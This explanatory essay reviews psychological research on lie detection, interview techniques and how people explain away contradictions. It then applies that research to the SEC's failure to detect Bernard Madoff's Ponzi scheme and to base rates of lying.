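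Some questions help observers detect lies much better than others. In *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare (2014) ran six studies of question sets designed to help or mislead observers. With useful questions, both students and experienced observers were more than 70% accurate. In the last study, accuracy ranged from 32% to 73%, depending largely on the questions. In two of the studies, the questions misled federal investigators but not students, so experience may make people less accurate if it teaches them to read too much into an answer.

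The highest scores come from experiments in which experts chose their own questions. In the first experiment in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert judged all 33 of his interviews correctly. In the second, five other experts conducted 89 interviews about possible cheating and judged 97.8% of them correctly. Students who watched recordings of the interviews scored 79.1% in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second.

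*Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes experiments in which students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes alongside a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The experimenter left the room, giving them a chance to look at the answers. In the first experiment, the interviewer then spent about four minutes asking how they had known the answers, how someone might cheat, and what their partner would say when questioned next. He threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but said cheating for the money would be less serious.

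These results depend heavily on confessions. In the first experiment, only four of the 33 students cheated, and all four confessed. An interviewer who judged every student honest would have scored 88%. The second experiment is stronger because 40 of the 89 sessions involved cheating, but interviewers obtained confessions in 34 of those. They made only two mistakes overall, which is impressive, but they had to detect a lie that nobody had admitted in only six sessions.

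Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015), in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*, criticised the experiments. According to Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, the critics called the results an artefact because the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair reply that high accuracy is possible when the content of an answer is informative and the interviewer can seek an honest confession, and that these conditions are common outside the laboratory.

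Getting a liar to confess is a good way to find out that he lied, and arguably a better skill than reading his face. But the experiments show that experts can get confessions from students who cheated at a quiz. They don't show that experts can tell whether a denial is true. Nobody confessed falsely in either experiment, but the interviews lasted only minutes and an innocent student had little to gain by confessing. Telling a frightened innocent suspect that the offence isn't so serious could lead to a false confession after several hours.

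Skill at judging honesty may also be limited to one kind of situation. In *Producing deception detection expertise*, 19 graduate students watched videos of people saying whether they had cheated on an exam, and learned the right answer after each one. Over five sets of videos, their accuracy rose from about 69% to about 89%. They then judged people who might have committed a mock robbery, and were right 46% of the time.

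### Holding back the evidence

The psychologists Maria Hartwig and Pär Anders Granhag developed an interview method called Strategic Use of Evidence, which relies less on the speaker's willingness to confess. The interviewer learns what she can beforehand, then asks for a full account. Next, she asks questions that would bring out any innocent explanation for the evidence. She reveals what she knows only after the speaker has committed himself.

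Suppose the woman with the football-watching flatmate had found a photograph of him at the stadium on Tuesday before she raised the subject. If she shows it to him first, he can say that he left work at eight and caught the second half. If she first asks when he left the office and whether he stopped anywhere, an honest man who had gone to the match would probably mention it. A liar who doesn't know about the photograph may well say that he worked until ten and came straight back. He can then no longer use his best excuse, that he left at eight and caught the second half.

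A listener learns more from a speaker's account if the speaker gives it before seeing the evidence, because a liar is then considerably more likely than an honest person to contradict that evidence. If the speaker sees the evidence first, a liar and an honest person can both give an account that fits it, so the listener learns almost nothing.

A Social Science Space summary of an article by Levine reports 85% accuracy with this kind of withholding. That matches a 2006 experiment by Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, in which 82 police trainees each interviewed one mock suspect. Of the 41 who had learned the method, 35 judged their suspect correctly (85%), compared with 23 of the 41 who hadn't (56%). Liars also contradicted the evidence more often when questioned by an interviewer trained in the method. The 29-point gap is very large for this field, and the trained interviewers achieved it by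 using evidence better, without needing to read faces.

It is still one experiment with invented crimes and suspects who faced no real punishment. HIG, a US government interrogation group, acknowledges in its review of interrogation research that most of the findings it discusses come from laboratories. The method also works only if the interviewer has evidence to withhold and the speaker doesn't guess what it is. A careful liar may give an account vague enough to fit whatever evidence emerges. An honest person may forget a stop on the way home and then seem to have hidden it, and this risk grows with the time between the event and the interview. The interviewer can surprise the speaker with each piece of evidence only once, because after that the speaker knows what his next account has to fit.

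## What do people do with a contradiction they have noticed?

The woman who has just heard about the goal now has two statements from her flatmate that seem to conflict. Research on reasoning suggests that people mostly look for an explanation of a contradiction rather than work out which statement is false. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and his collaborators did much of this research. Their participants solved puzzles in which nobody was accused of lying, so the results apply to excuses only indirectly.

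### How people notice a conflict

Statements are inconsistent if they can't all be true. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto propose in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* that people check for this by trying to imagine a situation in which all the statements are true, and judge them inconsistent if they can't.

One of their experiments used descriptions of a chair. In one version, the chair is saleable if and only if it is elegant, elegant if and only if it is stable, and saleable or stable or both. The chair that first comes to mind is saleable, elegant and stable, and it fits all three statements. In another version, the chair is unsaleable if and only if it is inelegant, inelegant if and only if it is unstable, and again saleable or stable or both. This is logically the same description, but people first imagine a chair that is unsaleable, inelegant and unstable. That chair doesn't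 fit the third statement, so they have to discard it and imagine another. Participants were right 97% of the time when the first chair they imagined was enough, and 39% of the time when it wasn't.

Presumably many of them saw a conflict where there was none, because they stopped looking too early. Listeners can make the same mistake about a speaker. If the office canteen really was showing the football, both of the flatmate's statements were true and the woman hadn't thought of a situation that fitted them. His excuse gives her one, and would do so just as well if it were false.

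People also miss real conflicts. Johnson-Laird and his co-authors give the example of Robinson Crusoe, who takes off his clothes to swim out to a wreck and then fills his pockets with biscuit, which few readers notice. People couldn't check all their beliefs for consistency anyway, because even a hundred simple statements allow 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of true and false, which would take over 40 quadrillion years to check at a million a second. Johnson-Laird and his co-authors suggest that people keep their beliefs in separate sets, which makes it easier to stay consistent within a set but allows conflicts between sets. This should help a liar whose stories concern different subjects.

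Sometimes people explain a conflict away without reporting it. *An explanatory reasoning framework for embodied agents* (Hiatt, Khemlani and Trafton, 2012) describes an experiment by José Otero and Walter Kintsch in which adults read early in a passage that scientists had achieved superconductivity only by cooling materials to near absolute zero, and at the end that they had achieved it by heating materials considerably. Of the readers who failed to detect the conflict, many remembered only one of the two sentences. Others remembered both but had found some way to discount one.

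### Giving up a belief or finding a cause

The traditional view, which goes back to William James, is that people who notice a contradiction should change their beliefs as little as possible. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gives the example of someone who believes that only employees were in a bank after four o'clock and that all the employees are honest. If she then learns that somebody stole money from the bank during that time, she has to give up one of these beliefs, but giving up both would discard information unnecessarily.

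Johnson-Laird thinks that people care more about how the conflict arose. *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, describes a 2011 study in which participants read that anyone bitten by a viper dies, and that someone was bitten but did not die. Participants suggested that the person had received an antidote or was wearing heavy clothing more often than they simply concluded that viper bites aren't always deadly. They also preferred these explanations when comparing them with the simpler corrections.

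People look for causes even when simple logic would answer the question. Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, describe a problem in which a gun fires if someone pulls the trigger, and the gun did not fire. It follows that nobody pulled the trigger, which is enough to explain why the gun didn't fire. Many people still preferred a causal explanation, such as that someone had unloaded the gun. Westerners and East Asians did this to a similar extent.

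When Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi set out the theory in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency* (2004), they proposed that people first detect the conflict, then withdraw a statement that doesn't fit the facts, and finally use what they know about causes to explain what happened. By 2014 Khemlani and his co-authors had moved the explanation before the withdrawal, so that people give up a belief as a side effect of explaining the conflict. Two experiments in *Cognitive changes from explanations* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2013) support the later order, because people who already had an explanation in mind were quicker to revise the statements.

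The theory also allows people to wait. Dieussaert and Schaeken (2005), in *Reasoning from Inconsistency*, note that someone who is no surer of one statement than another may put off resolving the conflict until she learns more. This is close to what Levine calls suspicion.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, tested the preference for explanations with three groups of about 60 people. A typical problem stated that worried people find it hard to concentrate, but that a particular person was worried and concentrated easily. When participants explained such conflicts themselves, they changed the general rule in 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify, for instance by allowing that some people cope well with worry. In the other 17%, they denied the particular fact, such as that this person was worried. A second group received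 ready-made explanations, and 86% of their revisions went beyond changing the particular fact.

Vasileiou and colleagues count a change to a general rule as larger than a change to a single fact, because the rule supports more conclusions. They acknowledge that some formal theories of belief revision treat the two changes as equally acceptable. Their third experiment mostly avoids this difficulty, because they broke the general rules into specific cases and counted how many statements people changed. In the simplest problems, one change was enough, but participants made an average of 2.14.

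People also find a conflict easier to explain when the general rule allows many exceptions. Johnson-Laird and a colleague tested this with pairs of rules, such as "if a television is on, it uses energy" and "if a television is on, it shows a picture". People can think of many reasons why a television that is on might show no picture, but very few why it might use no energy. When the fact broke the rule with many exceptions, participants accepted the conclusion from the other rule 57% of the time. When it broke the rule with few exceptions, they accepted the other conclusion only 21% of the time, apparently because they had begun to doubt that the television was on. The experiment had only 25 participants, but it suggests that liars have more room for excuses when the rule they have broken allows many exceptions. For example, someone who claims to have been at work could explain having seen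 football more easily than having been at the stadium.

### Conflicts about times and places

*Temporal explanations help resolve temporal conflicts* (Kelly and Khemlani, 2021) used problems much closer to an alibi. In one, the premises were that a concert ran from 9pm to 11pm, that Ruthie arrived at the hall at 11:30pm, and that she attended the concert. In the second experiment, 50 people chose between an explanation (the concert started two hours late), a refutation (Ruthie did not attend) and the answer that nothing followed. For inconsistent problems, they chose the explanation 82% of the time and the refutation 10%.

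This comparison was biased against the refutation. The researchers had presented Ruthie's attendance as a fact that participants had discovered, so denying it meant rejecting the statement they had most reason to believe. A third experiment corrected this by making both the explanation and the refutation concern the event's hours, and Kelly and Khemlani report that participants still often preferred the explanation. In the first experiment, where people wrote their own answers, explanations and direct refutations were about equally common, at 37% and 38% of all responses. So the preference is real but probably weaker than the 82% suggests.

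The options in the second experiment did not include the possibility that somebody had lied about the times or about Ruthie, though in ordinary life that is often the first alternative worth considering.

### Why a longer excuse can sound more likely

In *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies*, Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) asked people to judge how probable different explanations were. Participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone, and the cause alone as more probable than the effect alone. For a gun that failed to fire, the combined explanation would be that someone had unloaded it and so there were no bullets in it.

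These ratings can't be right, because the probability of both a cause *C* and its effect *E* is P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*), which is never greater than P(*C*). Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone unloaded the gun, and a 95% chance that it had no bullets if they did. The probability of both is 9.5%. Participants may have been judging how well each answer explained the misfire rather than how probable it was, but someone hearing an excuse could easily do the same.

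An excuse can therefore become more convincing as the speaker adds claims that could be false. "The canteen had the match on" is at least as probable as "the canteen had the match on because the manager supports the away team", but the second may sound better. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* summarises consistent research by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues, in which people rated explanations with several causes as better than simpler ones. Extra detail can still help a listener who checks it, because each added claim is another chance to catch a lie. The problem arises when a listener treats the detail itself as evidence.

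### When a contradiction spreads

Contradictions can also make people give up more beliefs than they need to. In the first of the domino experiments, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird gave 32 people short stories, such as one in which David puts a book on a shelf, the shelf collapses and a vase breaks. Participants were then told that one of the events had not happened, for example that David had never put the book there. For comparison, they also read about unrelated events, such as a creaking closet, a dripping tap and a lawn sprinkler. The table gives the share of the remaining events that participants still believed.

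| Event that the new fact denied | Causal story | Unrelated events |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 89% |
| Second | 55% | 79% |
| Third | 83% | 89% |

Participants doubted that the shelf had collapsed, even though it could have collapsed for some other reason, because they had supplied the causal links themselves and the denial removed the first one. Denying an event mostly made participants doubt the events that came after it. If the woman decided that her flatmate hadn't worked late, she would probably also doubt that he was tired on Wednesday from working late.

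After learning that one statement was false, participants still believed nearly all the statements about unrelated events in the same description. They don't seem to have concluded that its source was unreliable. The experiment didn't identify a speaker, so they had little reason to think about anyone's honesty, and listeners may react quite differently when they catch an actual person in a false statement. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that exposing one false statement will discredit the rest.

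### Explaining a conflict makes it harder to see

*Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) provides the most direct evidence that an explanation can hide a contradiction. In five studies, participants were given pairs of assertions in which an event conflicted with a generalisation, as in the viper problem, and had to explain some of the conflicts. When tested on whether the assertions were inconsistent, they were worse at detecting the inconsistencies they had already explained.

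The first study established the effect, and the second ruled out the explanation that participants were politely going along with what the researcher seemed to want. Having just been asked to explain how a person survived a viper bite, participants might have assumed that the researcher thought the story made sense, and been reluctant to call it inconsistent.

The next two studies tested whether any extra thinking about the assertions, not just explaining them, distracts people from the conflict between them. Control groups judged which of the events was more surprising, or justified such a judgment, and showed no loss in their ability to detect the inconsistency. In the last study, each participant carried out all the conditions, so differences between groups of people couldn't account for the result. The control conditions in all five studies confirmed that people could detect comparable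 inconsistencies they hadn't explained.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird think the explanation changes how people read the generalisation. Before explaining the viper problem, a participant takes "anyone bitten by a viper dies" to have no exceptions, so a survivor contradicts it. Once she thinks of an antidote, she takes it to mean that a bite is deadly unless something prevents it. The survivor is then an exception, and the participant no longer sees an inconsistency.

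She may not have made a mistake. Most generalisations in conversation have exceptions, and taking them all literally would make conversation tiring. *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of this research on Johnson-Laird's website, says that the habit helps people interpret generalisations sensibly, but that a plausible explanation can make them overlook an inconsistency whether or not the explanation is true.

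In the flatmates example, the woman supplied the generalisation herself, roughly that someone who is at work all evening can't watch the football. Once she accepts the canteen excuse, she adds an exception for offices that show the match. If she later thinks back to Tuesday, his two statements may no longer seem to conflict. She could also apply the exception the next time he describes a match from an evening when he was supposedly working. That last step is speculative, because the experiments tested whether people recognised conflicts they had already explained, not whether they missed new ones.

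This would make an excuse more powerful than Levine's theory implies. In his model, a listener who hears a mediocre excuse still counts the contradiction as evidence, so a second contradiction could add to it. If Khemlani and Johnson-Laird are right, a listener who has explained the first contradiction may stop counting it. A deceiver could then go undetected through a series of contradictions that would have exposed him if the listener had considered them together. Keeping a written record of each conflict before hearing the explanation might help, although nobody in these studies tried it.

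### Which excuses people accept

In a 1968 article called *Accounts*, the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman examined what people say when someone questions their behaviour. They distinguished excuses, in which a speaker admits that an act was wrong but denies full responsibility, from justifications, in which the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. "I mixed up the days" is an excuse, while "I lied because I was planning your surprise party" is a justification.

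The canteen explanation fits neither category, because the flatmate doesn't admit to doing anything that needs excusing, but people would ordinarily call it an excuse. It also does a liar the least harm of the three, since a listener who accepts it has nothing to forgive.

Scott and Lyman argued that listeners accept an account if it fits what everyone in their circle takes for granted and is serious enough for the offence. Heavy traffic will excuse a late arrival at dinner but not a missed wedding. An account can meet both conditions without being true.

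In 1987 the psychologist Bernard Weiner and his colleagues found that people who had let someone down tended to offer reasons outside their control, such as a car breaking down, and to conceal reasons such as not having felt like going. In one experiment, the researchers made participants late to meet another person and told them what kind of excuse to give. Good excuses reduced the other person's annoyance, while bad ones did little to help. Evidently people know which excuses work and choose those. An excuse that sounds right is therefore weak evidence of honesty, because a liar would have chosen it too.

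These experiments mainly measured how people felt about the speaker rather than whether they believed him. Someone can accept an apology for lateness without believing the excuse about the car.

### When the person under suspicion does the explaining

In most of the reasoning studies, participants invented the explanation themselves, and people may well prefer their own explanations to someone else's. The participants also had no reason to think that anyone was trying to fool them, whereas a suspect benefits if the listener accepts the excuse.

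The second experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues partly resembles hearing a suspect's excuse, because participants received explanations that other people had written. But the researchers told participants that the source was trustworthy so that they wouldn't discard the explanations. The experiment therefore shows how people revise their beliefs after accepting an explanation, but it doesn't test whether they would accept one from a suspect.

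Suspects play a more realistic part in research on alibis. In experiments that Elizabeth Olson and Gary Wells published in 2004, students acting as detectives found alibis more believable when physical evidence supported them. This suggests that people consider whether anything besides the suspect's word supports an explanation. However, the students were judging claims about where someone was, not explanations for a contradiction they had just caught. Interview experiments such as Hartwig and Granhag's come closer, since their suspects sometimes contradicted evidence that the interviewer had held back. But the accuracy figures are for the interviewers' final verdicts, which reflect both the contradictions and anything the suspects said to explain them.

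Suspicion could weaken the effects of an explanation or leave them intact. A listener who knows that a speaker has a motive to lie may look for flaws in an excuse she would otherwise have accepted. *(In)consistency matters*, an article about social media, notes that observers who see conflicting signs about a person often rely on the signs they consider more valid and discount the others. A suspicious listener might discount whatever the speaker says in his own defence. But the probing effect suggests that questioning a speaker can make his answer more believable, and a listener who likes him may want an innocent explanation as much as he does. The 2004 theory doesn't cover such wishes because, as *Motivated explanation* points out, it concerns the process of reasoning rather than the motives behind it.

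A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would let participants catch a speaker in a contradiction and vary whether the speaker or the participant explained it. They would also tell some participants that the speaker had a reason to lie. A day later, they would show everyone the original statements and ask whether the statements conflict.

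## Why did regulators accept Madoff's explanations?

Laboratory studies seldom let a suspect explain himself to people who already have reason to doubt him. Examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, spent months in that position with the New York stockbroker Bernard Madoff. They had received written warnings about him and noticed that his statements conflicted, but they accepted his answers when they asked about the conflicts.

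Madoff had a well-known business trading shares for other brokers. He also claimed to invest billions of dollars for clients, most of it from "feeder funds" that passed him their own customers' money. In fact he was running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with money from later ones, and the trades on his clients' statements were made up. He confessed in December 2008. Senators later put the sum he stole at $50 billion or more.

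The SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, then investigated why the agency had missed the fraud. His office searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people for *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009). In September, Kotz summarised the findings for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). Later that month, his office published a follow-up by outside consultants, *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009). OCIE was the SEC office that inspected financial firms.

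### Six complaints in sixteen years

Kotz counted six substantive complaints, some of which reached the SEC more than once:

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| 1992 | An investment company was offering "special" customers "100%" safe investments with high, steady returns. The SEC learned that Madoff was investing all the money. |
| 2000, 2001, 2005 | The financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent three versions of a complaint. The last listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". |
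| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff traded as much as he claimed, and noted that his returns had shown no relation to the stock market for over ten years. |
| April 2004 | SEC examiners found emails in which staff at another investment firm explained step by step why Madoff must be misrepresenting his trading. |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million suspected a sophisticated scheme "on a massive scale". |
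| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" reported that Madoff had mixed a client's assets with his firm's, and later that he kept two sets of records. |

Two magazine articles in 2001 also asked how Madoff's returns could be so consistent.

The SEC responded with three examinations, which are inspections of a firm's records, and two investigations by its Enforcement Division. The first examination and the first investigation took place in 1992, when the SEC suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme. The SEC made sure that the associate's customers got their money back but, according to Kotz, doesn't seem to have considered that Madoff might have taken that money from other clients. The examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps track of the shares that brokers hold, but they got them from Madoff instead of directly from the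 DTC.

The hedge fund manager's complaint led to an examination by the SEC's Washington office in 2004, and the emails led to one by its New York office in 2005. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff told the New York examiners. Markopolos's complaint led to the second investigation, which began in 2006. The Enforcement staff caught Madoff in lies almost immediately but accepted his explanations as plausible. According to *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, the law firm Cooley's summary of the August report, the "most egregious failure" was that the staff never checked his trades with DTC.

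### What Madoff said and which records would have settled it

Madoff said that he bought shares in a few dozen large companies and used options to limit his gains and losses. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price. The emails found in 2004 explained why this was impossible on the scale he claimed. The options exchanges didn't have enough trading volume, and he couldn't have found enough people to take the other side of private contracts. One of the New York examiners saw the problem and wrote in the margin of an article, "Who is writing these OTC contracts?" (OTC means "over the counter", or away from an exchange.)

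Madoff told the examiners that he had stopped using options after January 2004, and they dropped the subject. His answer contradicted both articles and the emails, and it removed a central part of the strategy that was supposed to explain his returns. The excuse was still clever, because someone who has stopped trading options has no recent options trades to show.

The examiners could have asked the Options Clearing Corporation, which processes trades on the options exchanges, or the feeder funds. Account statements for two of the funds showed no options trading in 2005, but trade confirmations that Madoff's firm had sent to one fund, Fairfield Sentry, did show it. Enforcement staff later asked the brokers' regulator, NASD, whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. NASD reported that he held none. This matched his excuse but contradicted the paperwork he was giving clients, and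 the staff took no further steps.

Madoff's account of his clients changed even more. He first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". One of the New York examiners testified to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that Madoff acknowledged the advisory business only after three or four weeks, when the examiners showed him the magazine articles. The examiner agreed that Madoff tended to change his story when they learned something new. A senior official in the New York office wrote in an email that "Bernie is 'fessing up". He seems to have seen the new story as progress towards the truth, although a liar who admits only what his questioners already know would behave the same way.

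The examiners had a list of the client funds, but nobody contacted any of them. The examiners could have asked the funds how many accounts they held and who made the trading decisions. Several of the funds were registered with the SEC, so it could have demanded their records.

Madoff said that Barclays cleared his trades in London, meaning that it made sure the shares and the money changed hands. A supervisor wrote to Barclays, which replied that it had no relevant transactions for the period but that a British affiliate had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. Nobody contacted the affiliate, and the examiner testified that he never saw the letter. When the supervisor later told the examiners to find out how the trades cleared, they asked Madoff. The examiner told Kotz that he had done nothing else to resolve the question.

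DTC's records would have been far more informative. The consultants obtained the records for 26 January 2005 and found that Madoff's firm held 90,200 shares across 14 large companies. His paperwork for Fairfield alone showed 35,682,300 shares in the same companies, nearly 400 times as many. Statements for another client's two funds also showed trades in about 1.64 million Oracle shares on 14 March 2005, a day for which Madoff's whole firm had reported trading about 137,000.

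Madoff could have replied that he had made the trades in Europe before the American markets opened. But the consultants point out that very few people traded American shares at those hours, so he was unlikely to have bought and sold hundreds of thousands of shares in each company every day. The records would therefore have left him with a much weaker excuse, which the SEC could have checked with European regulators.

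In one case the examiners helped Madoff explain himself. He said he used "gut feel" to decide when to enter and leave the market, based on watching his trading room, talking to European contacts and reading the trade press. The examiner found this strange and pressed him on it repeatedly. In June 2005 one examiner concluded that Madoff wasn't exploiting his other customers' orders, and suggested he was "extremely well connected" to information about European orders. The consultants note that nobody had done any analysis to support this suggestion. The examiner had invented an innocent-sounding cause for an anomaly, much as people do in experiments on contradictions.

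### Causes other than trust

Kotz and the consultants name several causes that don't require anyone to have believed Madoff.

The first reason is inexperience. The New York examiner had traded shares and options for several years but had been at the SEC for less than 18 months. The team had no branch chief, the manager who would normally supervise it, and he recalled a more senior official visiting the site once, for an afternoon. Madoff, whom the examiner called a "wonderful storyteller", dealt with the examiners in person every day for two and a half to three months.

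Both examinations also focused too narrowly on front-running, in which a broker trades for his own benefit just before carrying out a customer's large order. The Washington team chose it because it was their area of expertise, and Madoff repeatedly told the New York team that they should be looking for it. In testimony released by the SEC, an Enforcement attorney said she had learned that the New York examination focused on front-running, which was only the second allegation in Markopolos's report, after the Ponzi scheme.

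Staff were reluctant to seek outside data. In December 2003 the Washington team drafted a letter asking NASD for trading records but never sent it, because they thought the records would take too long to review. The team then moved to a project on mutual funds and never returned to Madoff. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing published as *Oversight of the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme* (2010), Kotz pointed out that the team would have received very little from NASD, since Madoff wasn't making the trades. In New York, a supervisor told the examiners not to contact the feeder funds, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money.

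Enforcement staff also discounted Markopolos because he wasn't an insider and had mentioned a bounty. Kotz told the senators that these reasons made little sense. Markopolos could have claimed a bounty only for exposing front-running, which he had called unlikely. The SEC's Boston office had taken him seriously and had made a special effort to get the New York office to do the same.

Kotz found no evidence of improper influence, though he had expected to find corruption because so many people had missed so much. He said that many of the junior staff had worked hard in the wrong direction.

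### How far the case supports truth-default theory

The examiners clearly did not assume that everything Madoff told them was true. They had been warned, they thought he was evasive, and one wrote to a supervisor that he was ready to "call his bluff". By Levine's account, they had plenty of triggers to abandon the truth-default.

But the regulators suspected the wrong kind of fraud. The examiner testified that they thought Madoff was cheating the market somehow and expected his trading documents to show how. "It just never occurred to anyone" that he would invent the documents. They doubted his explanation of how he made money but assumed the trades had happened, so they tested their suspicion against records he had made up. This is probably the case's best support for the theory. It also suggests that a truth-default can apply to one of a speaker's claims and not another.

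This testimony calls for some caution. The examiner gave it after Madoff had confessed, to investigators who were asking why he had missed the fraud, and "nobody thought of it" is a fairly comfortable answer. Nor was that answer true of the whole agency. The examiners who found the emails in 2004 saw in them "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all". The Enforcement staff had a complaint that a Ponzi scheme was highly likely, and reacted with disbelief. They had considered the possibility and rejected it, so they were making a judgment rather than believing Madoff by default.

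Street's rival account explains much of this about as well. The examiner said firms gave incomplete answers in almost every examination and most were unhappy to be examined. If honest firms also behave like this, Madoff's evasiveness was weak evidence of fraud, and the examiner would have relied on his general belief that large firms don't forge their trading records. That belief was reasonable for most firms, but he had specific warnings about Madoff's.

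The case gives less support to Levine's idea that suspicion fades back into belief. The New York supervisor later said that the team never found out why Madoff was making such returns, and that he couldn't rule out other illegal activity. By his account, he still had doubts when the SEC closed the examination. An organisation can accept an excuse by closing an examination even if its examiners aren't convinced.

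### Private firms with the same warnings

Kotz found that many private firms had looked into Madoff and decided it would be unwise to invest with him. They had no power to demand his records and relied on the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. Many didn't believe that such a common strategy could produce his returns, and several doubted that he was trading options because they could find no evidence of anyone on the other side of the trades.

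Kotz thinks these firms looked at the larger picture while SEC examiners worked through checklists. The firms also had an easier decision than the SEC, which needed a finding before it could act. A firm that felt uneasy could invest elsewhere without accusing Madoff or working out what he was doing. Kotz told the senators that many who doubted Madoff suspected something illegal other than a Ponzi scheme.

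By accepting Madoff's excuses, the SEC made him more believable to investors who had never heard them. When investors hesitated, Madoff pointed out that the SEC had already examined him. One sophisticated hedge fund investor told Kotz that he had seen Markopolos's complaint but had been sure Madoff wasn't running a Ponzi scheme, because he assumed the SEC would have caught it.

### Requiring a check

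The consultants recommended requiring examiners to verify a sample of trading or account data with independent third parties whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud. They also recommended that examiners stop relying on a firm's word about whether it had made its trades or who held its assets. The SEC's examinations office agreed to all 37 of their recommendations.

An independent check tests a claim against a source that the speaker doesn't control, so it works even if the examiner finds the speaker charming or the complaint absurd. This differs from telling examiners to be more suspicious. The New York examiners were already suspicious, which mostly led them to ask Madoff more questions, and he answered them. An independent check is also fairer to honest firms. In the laboratory, suspicion makes people disbelieve more truths as well as more lies, but an honest firm's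 records should match DTC's, apart from occasional clerical errors. If the check is compulsory, a nervous supervisor doesn't have to decide whether to risk offending a powerful man.

The consultants also suggested training examiners to interpret agitation, secrecy and anger, which seems much less promising. Madoff lost his temper, but the examiner said that most firms become agitated during an examination. Madoff could also manage the impression he made. According to CBS News' *Madoff Thought SEC Was in the Dark*, he testified without a lawyer partly so that the investigators would think he had nothing to hide.

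Madoff's own account suggests that checking with third parties would have exposed him. Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an Idiot* reports that he told Kotz of two moments when he thought "the jig was up". The first was during an SEC examination, when he assumed that the examiners would check with a third party. The second came after his testimony to Enforcement, when the staff asked for his DTC account number. In a press interview from prison, quoted by Discover, he said they asked for it on a Friday in 2006 and he expected to be caught on the Monday. Madoff is not a reliable witness, but the SEC's records confirm that nobody made either check.

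A compulsory check can still fail. Someone must first decide that a complaint contains a specific allegation of fraud, and the staff who dismissed Markopolos might have decided that his didn't. The check must also be able to test the claim. The consultants note that foreign institutions can hold US Treasury bills, so examiners would have struggled to verify Madoff's supposed holdings of them. Finally, the records must come directly from the third party, which the DTC records of 1992 did not.

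Staff also have to act on the replies they receive. The SEC wrote to Barclays and NASD, and both replies should have led to more questions. The consultants therefore recommended that staff leave a substantive issue open only if they had a good reason or a plan to pursue it, and that they refer anything they couldn't resolve to colleagues who could.

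## When is it reasonable to accept an excuse?

Whether a listener should accept an excuse depends on how common deception is among people in the speaker's position, how much the contradiction and the excuse should change the estimated chance that this speaker is being deceptive, and how serious a mistake would be. An SEC examiner who assumed that a large firm's trading records were genuine would have been right about nearly every firm he visited, so being wrong about Madoff doesn't by itself make the assumption a bad one.

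### How often people lie

Park and Levine's model weights judges' accuracy on truths and on lies by how common each is. With the same skill, Bond and DePaulo's judges would therefore be right about 60% of the time if nine messages in ten were honest and about 49% of the time if only one in ten was. Levine concludes that an accuracy figure from one mix of truths and lies doesn't apply to another.

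In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Judges' accuracy at telling truths from lies rose linearly with that share, with an average correlation of 0.61, whether they took part in the conversation or only watched it.

That last result bears on a dispute between Park and Levine and the communication researcher Judee Burgoon. According to her interpersonal deception theory, people are sensitive to whether the other person is telling the truth. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to her, argues that truth-bias makes listeners insensitive to deception even when they can interact with the speaker. The three experiments seem to favour Park and Levine. But the judges' habits are fixed in the model, and a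 listener who learns that most speakers are lying may well change hers.

If nine messages in ten are honest, someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time, while the judges are right only 60% of the time. Out of 100 messages, the judges would correctly call about 5 of the 10 lies deceptive and wrongly call about 35 of the 90 truths deceptive, so only 12% of their accusations would be right. This is a strong argument for believing people by default. Its weakness is that it counts every mistake equally, whether someone believes an insincere compliment or hands Madoff their savings.

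Surveys also suggest that a small share of people tell a large share of the lies. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in 24 hours. Sixty per cent said none, and 5% told almost half of the lies. The average was 1.65 lies per person, according to Serota and Levine (2014), so the top 5% must have told about 16 each and everyone else fewer than one on average. A British survey found a similar pattern. Up to 9.7% of the population are prolific liars, who tell about six white lies and three "big lies" a day, according to Quartz's *One in 10 Brits admits to lying pretty much all the time*.

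These are all self-reports, and a prolific liar may also lie on a survey about lying. Serota and Levine cite work by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere in which people's reports correlated with other measures of their lying, which is some reassurance.

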